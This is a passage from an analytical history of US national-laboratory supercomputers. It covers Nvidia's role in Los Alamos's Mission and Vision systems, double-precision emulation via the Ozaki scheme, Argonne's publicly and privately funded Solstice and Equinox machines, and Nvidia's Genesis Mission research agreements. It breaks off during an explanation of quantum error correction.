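Mission is the fifth in a series of large machines for the NNSA's weapons simulation programme. Vision will take over Venado's original role in unclassified research, running AI models and simulations of materials, fusion and nuclear energy. A third machine, Veritas, will arrive at about the same time, for research projects that Los Alamos chooses itself.

Mission will have three parts with different designs. The first, Starlight, consists of two racks with 72 Rubin GPUs each. NVIDIA also lists 2,300 Vera processors without GPUs, presumably for programs that would gain little from a GPU.

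In *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), Los Alamos National Laboratory promises more than three times the performance per processor of Crossroads, its current machine for weapons work, and more than four times the memory per core. Each Rubin GPU should have over 12 times the AI performance of the Hopper GPUs in Venado. None of these figures shows how fast either machine will be in double precision.

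In October 2025, NVIDIA expected Mission to be operating in late 2027. By July 2026, Los Alamos and the NNSA were saying that Mission and Vision would be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. The 2028 date could mean a slight delay, or just that Vision will come second.

### What Los Alamos means by co-design

Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, spoke of "codesigning these systems alongside HPE and NVIDIA from the ground up". Ben Santos, who directs the supercomputer platforms programme at Los Alamos, said the work included workload characterisation, the evaluation of design alternatives and preproduction assessments. This means laboratory staff measured the demands their programs placed on a chip, commented on possible designs, and tested hardware before its general release.

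That is advice and early access. Neither Los Alamos nor NNSA mentioned paying Nvidia for development, although HPE's contract could include some.

Galen Shipman, the laboratory's chief architect for these systems, said the joint work had focused on fast memory for each core and on "irregular applications", programs that jump between scattered pieces of data. His statement is better evidence of influence than anything published about Venado, because he described what Los Alamos wanted, but he did not name a feature that Nvidia changed as a result.

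Los Alamos mostly described this collaboration as work on processors, so it may well have influenced Vera. There is much less reason to think it shaped the Rubin GPU, which Nvidia designed largely for AI companies, so "from the ground up" is probably an exaggeration.

### Why double precision is a worry

Rubin will be far faster than Hopper at AI, but no faster at ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The "Highest Performance" FP64 GPU Ever Built* gives peak double-precision (FP64) speeds of 34 teraflops for Hopper, 40 for Blackwell and 33 for Rubin. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) advertised a rack of up to 144 Rubin GPUs with 5 petaflops of native double precision, carried out by the chips' own 64-bit units. The same rack offers more than 7 exaflops for AI, about 1,400 times as much.

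The number of GPUs Doudna needs for its promised tenfold gain over Perlmutter depends on how the gain is measured. Ten times Perlmutter's result on the TOP500 test would be about 790 petaflops, which would take at least 24,000 Rubin GPUs in native double precision, more than three times as many GPUs as Perlmutter has. A tenfold gain on AI, or on programs limited mainly by memory speed, would take far fewer.

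Programs limited by memory speed should do well on Rubin, which can read its memory at 22 terabytes a second, about 24 times as fast as the V100 in Summit. At 33 teraflops, Rubin can do 1.5 operations for each byte it reads. Faster arithmetic would not speed up a program that does fewer operations per byte than this, because memory speed would still limit it.

In the heat calculation described earlier, for example, updating a square takes seven operations. If the neighbouring temperatures are already on the chip, the GPU moves about 16 bytes to read one number and write another. That is 0.44 operations per byte, so even Rubin's modest double-precision speed would be more than enough.

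*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 131 pieces of code from 11 scientific programs and benchmarks. Memory limited most of the code on AMD's current chips, but the group estimated that arithmetic would become the limit for about 50 of the 131 on Rubin.

Those 50 would not necessarily run slower than before. At three operations per byte, Rubin would reach 33 teraflops, while AMD's MI355X, whose memory supplies 8 terabytes a second, could reach only 24. But at ten operations per byte, the MI355X would be more than twice as fast as Rubin.

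All the authors work for AMD, which plans to sell a chip for scientific computing, the MI430X, in 2027. AMD (2026) promises 200 teraflops of native double precision, based on engineering projections. But in its AI chips, AMD has made the same trade-off as Nvidia. The MI455X has only 5 teraflops of double precision, less than a sixth of Rubin's.

### Building long numbers from short ones

Nvidia's main answer is to use the fast AI units for double-precision work. The method, which works for matrix multiplication, is called the Ozaki scheme after Katsuhisa Ozaki, who published it with colleagues in 2012. It splits the numbers into short pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results, as *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) explains.

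Suppose a chip can multiply only two-digit whole numbers, though it can add longer ones exactly. We want to calculate

1234 × 5678 + 2143 × 3125.

We first split each number in two, so that 1234 becomes 12 and 34. Then we multiply the pieces and keep a separate total for each combination:

| Pieces | Calculation | Total | Value after adding zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| First × first | 12 × 56 + 21 × 31 | 1,323 | 13,230,000 |
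| First × second | 12 × 78 + 21 × 25 | 1,461 | 146,100 |
| Second × first | 34 × 56 + 43 × 31 | 3,237 | 323,700 |
| Second × second | 34 × 78 + 43 × 25 | 3,727 | 3,727 |

The last column adds up to 13,703,527, which is exactly right, although the chip never multiplied anything longer than two digits.

Every entry in a matrix product is a sum like this one, so each row of the table becomes a whole matrix multiplication, which Tensor Cores do very quickly. A double-precision number has 53 significant bits and needs eight pieces if each piece stores seven bits and a sign. That gives 64 multiplications, but many affect only digits beyond double precision, and leaving these out reduces the number to 36. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid storing a sign in every piece, so that seven pieces are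 enough and only 28 multiplications are needed.

Doing 28 multiplications instead of one is worthwhile only if each is much more than 28 times as fast. According to *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation* (2025), 8-bit whole-number arithmetic was about 30 times as fast as double precision on Hopper and well over 100 times as fast on Blackwell. The scheme therefore became attractive partly because Nvidia had let native double precision fall so far behind 8-bit arithmetic.

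A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of pieces. To multiply 17 by 23, we can divide both by 7, 8 and 9. The remainders are 3, 1 and 8 for 17, and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying them in pairs gives 6, 7 and 40, and 40 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 9. The only whole number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) with the remainders 6, 7 and 4 is 391, which is the correct answer. For double precision, the method needs 15 or 16 divisors and one matrix multiplication for each.

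### How fast emulation is

Świrydowicz and colleagues tested Ozaki II on two Nvidia Blackwell chips, the B200 and the GB300. Nvidia cut the GB300's native double-precision speed to little more than one teraflop. The table shows speeds in teraflops for multiplying two square matrices. The emulated results use 8-bit whole numbers on the B200 and an 8-bit floating-point format on the GB300.

| Rows and columns | B200, native | B200, emulated | GB300, native | GB300, emulated |
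|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 1.05 | 4.6 |
| 4,096 | 35.2 | 73.8 | 1.10 | 30.8 |
| 16,384 | 35.9 | 131.1 | 1.10 | 63.8 |

On the B200, emulation was 3.6 times as fast as native arithmetic for the largest matrices in the table, but less than a third as fast for the smallest, because preparing the numbers and reassembling the answer took too long. The GB300's 58-fold gain mostly reflects how slow the chip is without emulation. Its best speed in the table, with emulation, is less than twice the B200's native speed.

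Better software can improve on these results. *EmuGEMM* (2026) reports 165 teraflops on the B200, 4.6 times the native speed. On the GH200, the Hopper superchip used in Venado, the gain was only 1.6-fold, from 58 to 94 teraflops. For Rubin, Nvidia gives a figure of 200 teraflops with emulation, six times the native peak.

Whole calculations speed up less than the matrix multiplications within them. Schwarz and colleagues, who all work for Nvidia, made matrix multiplication up to 13.2 times as fast on the RTX Pro 6000, a card with very little native double precision. When they used the faster multiplication in QR factorisation, a common way of solving systems of equations, the factorisation ran at most 3.7 times as fast, as expected from Amdahl's law.

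### How accurate it is

Emulation works less well when a matrix contains both very large and very small numbers. Each double-precision number has its own scale, a power of two, but the Ozaki scheme uses one scale for a whole row or column. The small numbers then need extra bits, or they lose their last digits.

Before each multiplication, the method of Schwarz and colleagues estimates how many extra bits are needed. For two lists of numbers, it adds the highest power of two in each list and subtracts the highest power in any of the products that the calculation needs. For the lists (2<sup>20</sup>, 1) and (1, 2<sup>20</sup>), the highest power is 20 in both lists and in each product, so the method needs 20 + 20 − 20 = 20 extra bits, plus one for safety. That means ten pieces instead of seven, and about twice as many multiplications. In the worst case, a number could need about 2,100 bits.

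Świrydowicz and colleagues showed that Ozaki II can give wrong answers when it uses too few bits. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the corresponding rows of the other by the same powers, which should leave the product unchanged. Native double precision gave the same answer as before. Ozaki II gradually lost accuracy as the range of exponents grew, and its answers were badly wrong when the exponents ran from about −34 to 34, even with 16 divisors.

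That test used research software from the Japanese institute RIKEN. The software lacks the safeguards in Nvidia's own library, cuBLAS, which estimates how many bits it needs and switches to native arithmetic if it would need too many. These checks took less than 10% of the running time. *How to grade the accuracy of the BLAS* (2026) tested cuBLAS on a B200 with a similarly difficult problem. The library detected the wide range, switched to native arithmetic and received the top grade for accuracy. When the testers deliberately gave it a false range, the errors were large.

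The safeguards answer much of the objection about accuracy, but they rely on the hardware that emulation was meant to replace. A difficult matrix would therefore run at up to 40 teraflops on a B200 but at only about one on a GB300. At 33 teraflops, Rubin is a much safer choice for a laboratory than the GB300.

*Accurate Products, Inaccurate Inverse* (2026) found that a program could calculate a matrix's inverse inaccurately even when its emulated multiplications were accurate. Emulation can also handle infinities and other special values differently from native arithmetic, although Nvidia's system switches to native arithmetic if it finds them in the input.

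With emulation, Świrydowicz and colleagues got bit-for-bit identical results from AMD's chip and both of Nvidia's, whereas the results from native arithmetic differed slightly. This would help a laboratory that wants to repeat a calculation on another machine. But emulated results do not match native ones bit for bit, as *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out, so scientists would still have to check new runs against their older ones.

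### How much of science is matrix multiplication?

The more serious objection is that most simulations do not spend their time multiplying large matrices. Of the 11 programs in Świrydowicz and colleagues' sample, ten did not, and the exception was evidently the TOP500 test. Emulation could therefore raise a machine's score on that test without helping most of its users.

The sample has some weaknesses. Several of the 11 programs are benchmarks or simplified versions of larger codes, and none simulates electrons in materials. Programs in that field, such as Titan's magnetism program, use a lot of matrix multiplication, and *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026) tried emulation there. The group's estimate that less than 10% of scientific computing would benefit may therefore be too low for Doudna, which will serve many materials scientists. The estimate is more plausible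 for Mission, because the sample included simplified programs for shock waves and particle transport, both important in weapons work.

Emulation also needs more memory. Two matrices with 40,960 rows and columns each, together with their product, take up 37.5 gigabytes. Emulation with 16 divisors raises this to about 120 gigabytes, and the B200 ran out of memory with matrices of this size. Glenn K. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, notes that lack of memory already limits many scientific programs.

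In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) makes the strongest case for emulation, arguing that it could help even with calculations normally limited by memory speed. Native double precision is so slow on a chip like the GB300 that arithmetic often becomes the limit instead, so the faster units can help. He also reports that the Genesis Mission has identified the Ozaki scheme as its fallback for accurate simulation on AI hardware.

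But the second paper in his series, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), limits this claim. It examines the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal or a flow into waves and is common in simulations of turbulence. Software emulation can achieve full accuracy without double-precision units, but on Rubin it would be slower than using the chip's native ones. The chip would have to change for emulation to be worthwhile.

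The evidence supports using emulation to supplement native double precision, not to replace it. Argonne researchers are still studying when emulation is safe and how much overhead it adds, according to the laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*. For the irregular programs at Los Alamos, fast memory may matter more than either kind of arithmetic, though we can't check this for Mission's classified software.

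### Nvidia's other reply

Nvidia has also started to emphasise hardware for simulation. Its June 2026 announcement promoted Rubin's native double precision. In November it unveiled Rubin HPC, a GPU for scientific work that it plans to ship in 2028 (Deutscher, 2026, *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries*). The chip will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores, compared with 28,672 in Rubin, and special support for data that consists mostly of zeros.

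Lilly's *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (2026) reported that Nvidia promises three times the performance of Blackwell from Rubin HPC. But TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026) noted that the company did not say whether the chip would emphasize native double precision more. If each core did as much double-precision arithmetic as a Rubin core, 50,000 of them would reach about 58 teraflops, well short of the 200 that AMD promises. In any case, Rubin HPC will come too late for Doudna, and Los Alamos has ordered the standard Rubin.

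## Argonne's machines with shared public and private funding

Argonne is getting its newest and largest Nvidia machines under a different kind of agreement, which combines public and private funding. On 28 October 2025, the Energy Department, Argonne, Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle announced two AI supercomputers for the laboratory. Solstice is to have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox 10,000.

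The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a plan with three phases. Oracle would immediately give the department's researchers access to AI computers with Hopper and Blackwell chips. Equinox would arrive at Argonne in 2026, and Solstice would follow on a date the department did not give. The government paid for all the earlier machines in this history whose funding we know, but under this plan government and industry would share both the investment and the computing power.

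NVIDIA (2025) described Solstice as including "industry investments and use cases", so companies are to invest in the machine and run their own work on it. Nvidia applied this description only to Solstice, so Equinox may have different terms.

### What the partners have disclosed

| Question | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Government and industry both invest | The total cost and each side's share |
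| Who owns the hardware? | Nothing | Whether it will belong to the government, Oracle, Nvidia or someone else |
| Who provides the site? | Both machines will be at Argonne | Who pays for any new buildings |
| Who supplies the electricity? | Nothing | The amount, the source and who pays |
| Who gets the computing time? | Government and industry share it | The split, the companies involved and who has priority |

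Nvidia's announcement is unclear about who is paying. Its subtitle refers to a "Bold US Investment of 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs", which suggests that the government is buying the chips, but the text mentions investment by industry.

The best evidence of Argonne's terms is a similar deal with AMD at Oak Ridge, announced the day before. An Energy Department official told Reuters that the department would host the Oak Ridge computers, the companies would provide them and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power. Argonne's terms may well be similar, but none of the partners has confirmed this.

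It is also unclear who will run the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers* pointed out that Oracle mainly rents out computing and does not usually build custom supercomputers. When Oracle installs equipment at a customer's site, it normally manages it with its own software. If it does so at Argonne, the laboratory would be more like a cloud customer with the hardware on site than the operator of a supercomputer.

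Electricity could be a large part of the government's contribution. An eight-chip Blackwell server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA (2024). At that rate, Solstice would need up to 179 megawatts before cooling, more than four times as much as Aurora, Argonne's exascale machine. Drawing that much power all year would cost about $94 million at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A rough example shows why the split of computing time matters. Suppose the companies pay $4 billion for the machine, or $40,000 per chip, the top of the price range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave for Blackwell in 2024. The government provides the site and pays about $470 million for five years of electricity.

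If the department gets a quarter of the computing time, it receives capacity that would have cost about $1.1 billion to buy and run by itself. A tenth would be worth $447 million, slightly less than the department spent on electricity, and it would break even at about 10.5%. The real machine would probably cost more than $4 billion, because servers, networks and buildings add to the price of the chips, and that would lower the break-even share. Without the actual percentage, nobody outside the deal can tell whether it is a bargain for the public.

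### The seven new systems

Argonne announced three smaller Nvidia machines, Tara, Minerva and Janus, on the same day. They are part of what the laboratory called an existing partnership with Nvidia, HPE and World Wide Technology, a company that supplies and installs computer equipment. They are not part of the agreement with Oracle.

Nvidia counts seven new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos: the five Argonne machines, plus Mission and Vision at Los Alamos. Porter's *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide* makes clear that the count includes Solstice and Equinox. Constantin's report of the October 2026 pledge mentions the department's largest supercomputer and then seven new systems, but that supercomputer is one of the seven.

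The seven also differ enormously in size. Solstice is to have more than 1,500 times as many GPUs as Minerva or Janus.

| Argonne machine | Nvidia GPUs | Promised date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | 100,000 Blackwell | None given | No report of delivery |
| Equinox | 10,000 Blackwell | First half of 2026 | No report of completion, apparently late |
| Tara | 2,688 Hopper | None given | Apparently in service since November |
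| Minerva | 64 Blackwell | None given | Open to users since 2025 |
| Janus | 64 Hopper | None given | Open to users since 2025 |

Marshall (2025), in *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*, also gave the first half of 2026 as the date for Equinox. But Amir (2026), in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, called Oak Ridge's Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, on 20 November, which suggests that Equinox was not yet running. The department had promised Equinox only for sometime in 2026, so the machine could still just meet that date.

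Solstice has no set deadline. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* gives its timing only as "in the coming years".

The evidence on Tara is better. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) listed it in August training slides as an HPE machine with 672 nodes of four GH200 superchips each, or 2,688 superchips in all. In November, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported that the United States had put a supercomputer with 2,688 Nvidia chips into service for science (*2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*). The chip counts match, so this was very probably Tara.

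If so, about 2,800 of the 112,800 Nvidia GPUs announced for Argonne, or 2.5%, are in use. The rest are for the two machines with Oracle.

### What the smaller machines do

ALCF, Argonne's computing facility, intends Janus mainly for training people to use AI and supercomputers. Minerva and Tara are for inference, which means running AI models that are already trained.

Argonne offers inference as a service. Researchers log in and send questions to a model through a web page, or have a program send thousands automatically. The service loads the model onto GPUs if it isn't already running, and can shut it down when nobody is using it. The available models include open models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as AuroraGPT, which Argonne developed, according to ALCF's *AI Inference*. Researchers at other Energy Department laboratories can request access.

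Such a service needs a lot of memory, because its GPUs must hold the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with a trillion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Each of Tara's GPUs has 96 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 11 of them. Tara could hold more than 200 copies, though the questions and answers being processed also take up memory.

In July 2026, Argonne's web page still described Minerva and Tara as future additions to the service, but the August slides listed both among the service's hardware.

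All three machines seem to be ordinary purchases. Argonne said it was "partnering with NVIDIA to acquire Tara", but did not mention any investment by Nvidia or any share of the computing time for companies, so the deal counts as a sale under the definition at the start of this history.

### What 2,200 exaflops means

Nvidia advertised Solstice and Equinox as having a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". This isn't directly comparable to the 1.8 exaflops reached by El Capitan, the fastest US machine on the TOP500, because the two figures are for different kinds of arithmetic.

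Nvidia did not give the precision of the 2,200-exaflop figure in its announcement, and HotHardware guessed in *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* that it was 4-bit or 8-bit. A comparison with Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas with 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, shows that it was 4-bit. Porter wrote that Horizon can deliver up to 80 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, which is 20 petaflops per chip, and dividing 2,200 exaflops by 110,000 chips gives the same result.

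Even for 4-bit numbers, 20 petaflops is a favourable figure. Nvidia's chips have a mode that skips zeros in tables where at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Nvidia counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, which doubles the advertised speed. Many AI models don't have zeros in this pattern, so the chip must do every multiplication and runs at half the advertised speed. For the original version of Blackwell, that means 10 petaflops per chip, or 1,100 exaflops for both machines.

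Nvidia's data sheet for a server with eight B200 chips shows the same doubling. It gives two speeds for 4-bit arithmetic, 144 and 72 petaflops. (ALCF gives 144 petaflops as the peak speed of Minerva, but Minerva has eight of these servers. The whole machine should reach about 1,150.)

Porter also wrote that a machine of Solstice's size could provide 1,000 exaflops for training AI models, or 10 petaflops per chip. That is half of the 2,000 exaflops that would be Solstice's share of the advertised total, though Nvidia published both figures.

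The machines' double-precision speed depends on which version of Blackwell they use. The original version can do about 40 teraflops, but the later GB300 reached only 1.1 teraflops in the AMD researchers' tests described earlier. HotHardware noted that Nvidia had not specified the version. Porter's estimate assumed GB200 systems, which contain the original version, but he did not say that Solstice would use them.

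| Type of arithmetic | Per chip | 110,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, counting skipped zeros | 20 petaflops | 2,200 exaflops |
| 4-bit, without skipping (original Blackwell) | 10 petaflops | 1,100 exaflops |
| Double precision, original Blackwell | 40 teraflops | 4.4 exaflops |
| Double precision, GB300 | 1.1 teraflops | 0.12 exaflops |

With the original version, Solstice and Equinox together would have a theoretical peak about 1.6 times El Capitan's 2.8 exaflops. El Capitan reaches about 65% of its peak on the TOP500 test. At that rate, the two machines would score just under 3 exaflops if Argonne could run them as one computer. This would be the fastest US result, but far short of a thousand times the speed of the existing machines.

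With GB300 chips, the total would be lower than Summit's 201-petaflop peak, and Equinox alone would have about 11 petaflops. Tara would have roughly 90 petaflops with a quarter as many chips as Equinox.

Emulation would mainly help programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, so Argonne's choice of chip could determine whether Solstice is useful for much besides AI. The advertised speed of 2,200 exaflops does not show which chip Argonne chose.

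### The parallel deal at Oak Ridge

The Oak Ridge deal also covers two machines, Lux and Discovery. HPE is building both with AMD's chips, and Oracle is involved in Lux. The department valued the whole deal at about $1 billion in public and private money but did not publish how much each side would pay.

In both deals, a smaller AI machine comes first and a larger one later. Roach reported that Lux uses the MI355X, a chip that AMD was already selling. Lux opened in November 2026, the same week it joined the TOP500. AMD had planned to deploy it early that year.

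Discovery is due to start operating in 2029, according to *Sunita Chandrasekaran testing limits of next-gen supercomputer* (Kumar, 2026). Research teams are already preparing for it, as others did for Titan and Summit. One of these teams is at the University of Delaware (UDaily, *UD team tapped to push next-gen supercomputer to its limits*, 2026). Discovery will use AMD's MI430X chip, which has strong native double precision, so it should suit conventional simulations as well as AI.

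Public information about the Oak Ridge deal includes its value, a start date for the larger machine and a test result for the smaller one. None of these details is public for Solstice or Equinox.

Oak Ridge also asked companies for bids on Discovery in 2024, more than a year before the department presented the machine as part of a new kind of partnership. The draft development contract mentioned earlier was for Discovery. A deal with shared funding can therefore include a machine that went through normal competitive bidding.

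### Does the model save time and public money?

The department's main argument for shared funding is that it would bring supercomputers online faster. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called it "a new commonsense approach to computing partnerships".

Lux provides some support, since it opened about 13 months after the announcement, whereas Frontier took three years from contract to first exascale result and Aurora took more than five. But Frontier and Aurora depended on chips that did not exist when the laboratories ordered them, while Lux used a chip that AMD was already selling. A laboratory could have saved much of the same time by buying existing chips in the ordinary way. Minerva and Janus, which apparently were ordinary purchases, opened before either Lux or Equinox. Discovery, which needs a new chip, will take more than three years from the announcement.

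The evidence that shared funding itself saves time is weak so far. Equinox is a fairer test of this because it uses a chip already on sale and a new type of contract, and it appears to have missed the date Nvidia gave. None of the partners has explained the delay, which might come from the building, the power supply, the negotiations or something else.

The stronger argument for shared funding is that if companies provide most of the capital, government researchers could use a much larger computer than the department could afford alone. At the prices Huang gave, the chips in Solstice could cost $3–4 billion, five or more times the total price of Frontier or El Capitan. The department would struggle to get that from Congress for one machine. Even if researchers got only a tenth of Solstice, their share would be as large as Equinox.

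Shared funding also moves some of the risk to the companies. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, but an owner that can sell its share of the computing time to commercial customers can recover some of the cost while the chips are new. A laboratory that buys a machine outright has to keep using it for five years or more. This benefit depends on the companies owning the hardware, which the partners have not confirmed for either Argonne machine.

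### Competition, private use and dependence on Nvidia

The most obvious objection is that the government may have chosen its partners without a competition. The government chose Summit and Sierra through an open competition, but the announcements of Solstice and Equinox mention no request for proposals or rival bids.

In the department's defence, a competition takes time and matters less if the companies are mostly spending their own money. The department also made its deals with AMD and Nvidia within two days of each other, so it did not give everything to one chip maker.

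But giving each company a machine is different from making them compete for one. An Argonne site with a large power supply, next to some of the government's best scientific instruments, is valuable to companies that are short of places to put chips. The department could have offered the site to several of them and chosen the one that promised researchers the largest share of the computing time. It did something similar in 2025, when it invited competing proposals for private AI data centres on some of its other land.

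The objection to private use of a public site is weaker in principle. Companies already run experiments and calculations at the national laboratories, and they usually pay the full cost if they want to keep the results secret. At Argonne, though, companies would get computing time by investing in the machine. They might not have to apply for it or publish their results, and their work might be unrelated to the department's research.

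This could be acceptable if the public share is large and guaranteed. The contract would still need to settle whether a company that needs the whole machine for a month to train a model can delay the scientists, and whose work stops if a power shortage forces Argonne to shut down half the chips. Both machines will also connect to the department's scientific instruments and data, and the partners have not explained what commercial users would be able to see. The contract may settle these questions, but its terms are not public.

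There is no public sign of an audit or a congressional inquiry into the agreement. The department has not answered in detail the objections about competition or private use, and has replied generally that it has a long history of public-private partnerships in supercomputing. It does have that history, but in the earlier partnerships it paid for research or machines under terms that were much easier to check.

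The third concern is dependence on Nvidia, which will supply the GPUs and the network for both machines. Researchers are also to use Nvidia's Megatron-Core to train AI models and its TensorRT to run them. TensorRT works only on Nvidia's chips, so a laboratory that builds its research tools around it would have to replace it when switching to another supplier's chips.

The problem is probably less serious than it was with CUDA and simulation programs. A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, and other companies' chips can run it with different software. Argonne also has alternatives on site, including Aurora, which uses Intel's GPUs, and AI chips it is testing from smaller companies such as Cerebras and SambaNova. These would help keep its staff's skills broad, but the test machines are tiny compared with Solstice.

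Ownership could matter more than software. Oak Ridge could switch from Nvidia to AMD when it replaced Summit with Frontier because the laboratory decided what to buy. If Oracle or Nvidia owns Solstice, that company could also have a say in what replaces it, and Argonne might have to accept Nvidia's next chips or lose its share of the machine.

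## Joint research agreements under the Genesis Mission

On 18 December 2025, seven weeks after announcing the Argonne machines, the Energy Department named Nvidia as one of 24 organisations that had signed memoranda of understanding for the Genesis Mission. The department held a separate competition for research money in 2026, and Nvidia has joined more than half of the winning teams.

### What Nvidia signed

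Under a memorandum of this kind, each side usually pays its own costs and can leave when it likes. A binding contract sometimes follows, often a cooperative research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, a laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and computing time to a joint project but cannot pay the company. The agreement also settles who owns any inventions. To pay a company for research, the department uses an award or a contract, as it did with FastForward.

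Nvidia says its memorandum covers AI for manufacturing and supply chains, open-source AI, robotics, digital twins (detailed computer models of real equipment), nuclear fission, fusion and quantum computing. The company listed materials, biology, geothermal energy and environmental cleanup as possible additions. It announced no budget, deadline or deliverable for any of these, and the list is broad enough to cover almost any project Nvidia might start with a laboratory.

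The Department of Energy said that some of the 24 signatories had active projects with the laboratories, while others had only expressed interest when it asked for ideas.

The department also promised that products made for the Genesis Mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning they should not depend on one company's type of chip. A program written with Kokkos could meet this standard, but one written in CUDA would not. The promise matters to Nvidia's competitors, several of which also signed, including AMD, Intel and Cerebras.

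But the department did not define how well a product must work on other chips. A program that runs a tenth as fast on AMD's GPUs as on Nvidia's could count as portable, though few scientists would use it there. Nvidia has offered to help integrate the mission's research platform, which gives it a chance to make its own tools the convenient choice.

Open AI models may do more for portability than the promise, because anyone can download them and adapt them to different chips. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, estimated that about 75% of the text and data laboratory staff process with AI would need to go through open models to keep costs down, EconoTimes reported.

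### The consortium and the competition

The Genesis Mission Consortium, set up in February 2026, brings companies and other organisations together in working groups where they can pool expertise and offer resources. The department awards research money through a separate competition, so joining the consortium or signing a memorandum doesn't entitle a company to an award.

Teams could apply for a small first-phase award to show that their idea worked, or for a larger second-phase award. The second phase offered $6–15 million over three years to teams of 15 to 25 people, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. Second-phase teams had to include a private partner, while first-phase teams were only encouraged to find one.

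In July 2026, the department selected 278 of the more than 5,000 proposals, or fewer than 6%. Selection only began negotiations, and the department could still withdraw without paying anything. Teams that complete the process also get access to supercomputers and to companies' AI models and software.

| | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
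| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Non-profit organisations | 4 | 13 |
| Others | 0 | 14 |

Companies were the largest group of participants in the first Genesis Mission projects but led only 7% of them, according to figures in the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Most companies joined a team led by a university or laboratory.

These were the first projects from this competition, although the department called them the first Genesis Mission projects. It had already awarded $320 million for the mission in December 2025, some of it for automated laboratories and preparing scientific data for AI (insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025)).

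### Nvidia's share of the projects

Ian Buck, who led the development of CUDA and now runs Nvidia's supercomputing business, said in December 2026 that the company was involved in more than 170 first-phase projects and all 14 second-phase "challenges". If by "challenges" he meant second-phase awards, the other 283 of the year's 297 projects belong to the first phase, and Nvidia is involved in about 60% of them.

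The published second-phase awards come to only 13, twelve from October and one from July. The department's total of 297 is also one more than its July and October selections combined, so it probably added a second-phase project between those two months.

"Involved" could mean anything from an Nvidia researcher working on a project every week to a team using the company's software with occasional help. The rule about private partners explains why every large team includes a company, but not why Nvidia is in all of them. Nvidia was an obvious partner to ask because its chips run most AI research and it had worked with many of these laboratories before.

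Constantin reported that Nvidia's second-phase projects include work on quantum computing, fusion, accelerator design and microelectronics, but did not name the projects. Four of the October awards match these subjects.

| Subject | Project | Lead | Aim | Nvidia's participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | Digital twin of the SPARC reactor | Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company | Simulate and improve the reactor's operation | Confirmed by Buck |
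| Microelectronics | AXESS | Fermilab | Design chips faster for space, high radiation and extreme cold | Inferred from the subject and Buck's count |
| Accelerator design | MOAT-Core | Berkeley | Build a shared AI platform to design and run particle accelerators | Inferred from the subject and Buck's count |
| Quantum computing | ASQC | Harvard University | Design error correction and scientific applications together | Inferred from the subject and Buck's count |

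The Department of Energy did not say how much each project would receive. The 12 awards total $159 million, an average of $13.25 million each. It isn't clear whether Nvidia receives any of this money or pays for its own work. Fermilab (2026) announced that it would lead a quantum project as well as the microelectronics one, so Nvidia's quantum work may include that project too.

The largest award went to a nuclear fission project. In July, the department selected the three-year, $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply. The award is four times the advertised maximum for the second phase. The project is very probably Prometheus, led by Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State called Prometheus the first second-phase award. The laboratory and Nvidia were already partners on the department's nuclear energy challenge.

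Buck gave a more specific example from Argonne, where he said a joint project had cut a cycle of materials simulation, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. That would be useful, but he gave no exact times, and faster reporting would be less impressive than faster simulations.

### Why quantum error correction needs a fast ordinary computer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. Quantum computers use these combinations to solve certain problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long. But qubits are fragile, and today's machines typically make one error every few hundred or few thousand operations. Many useful calculations would need billions of operations.

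The remedy is to spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across several physical ones. To detect errors, the machine can check whether two qubits have the same value without finding out what the value is, because reading them directly would destroy the combination.

With three qubits that should all match, two such checks are enough to locate a single flipped qubit:

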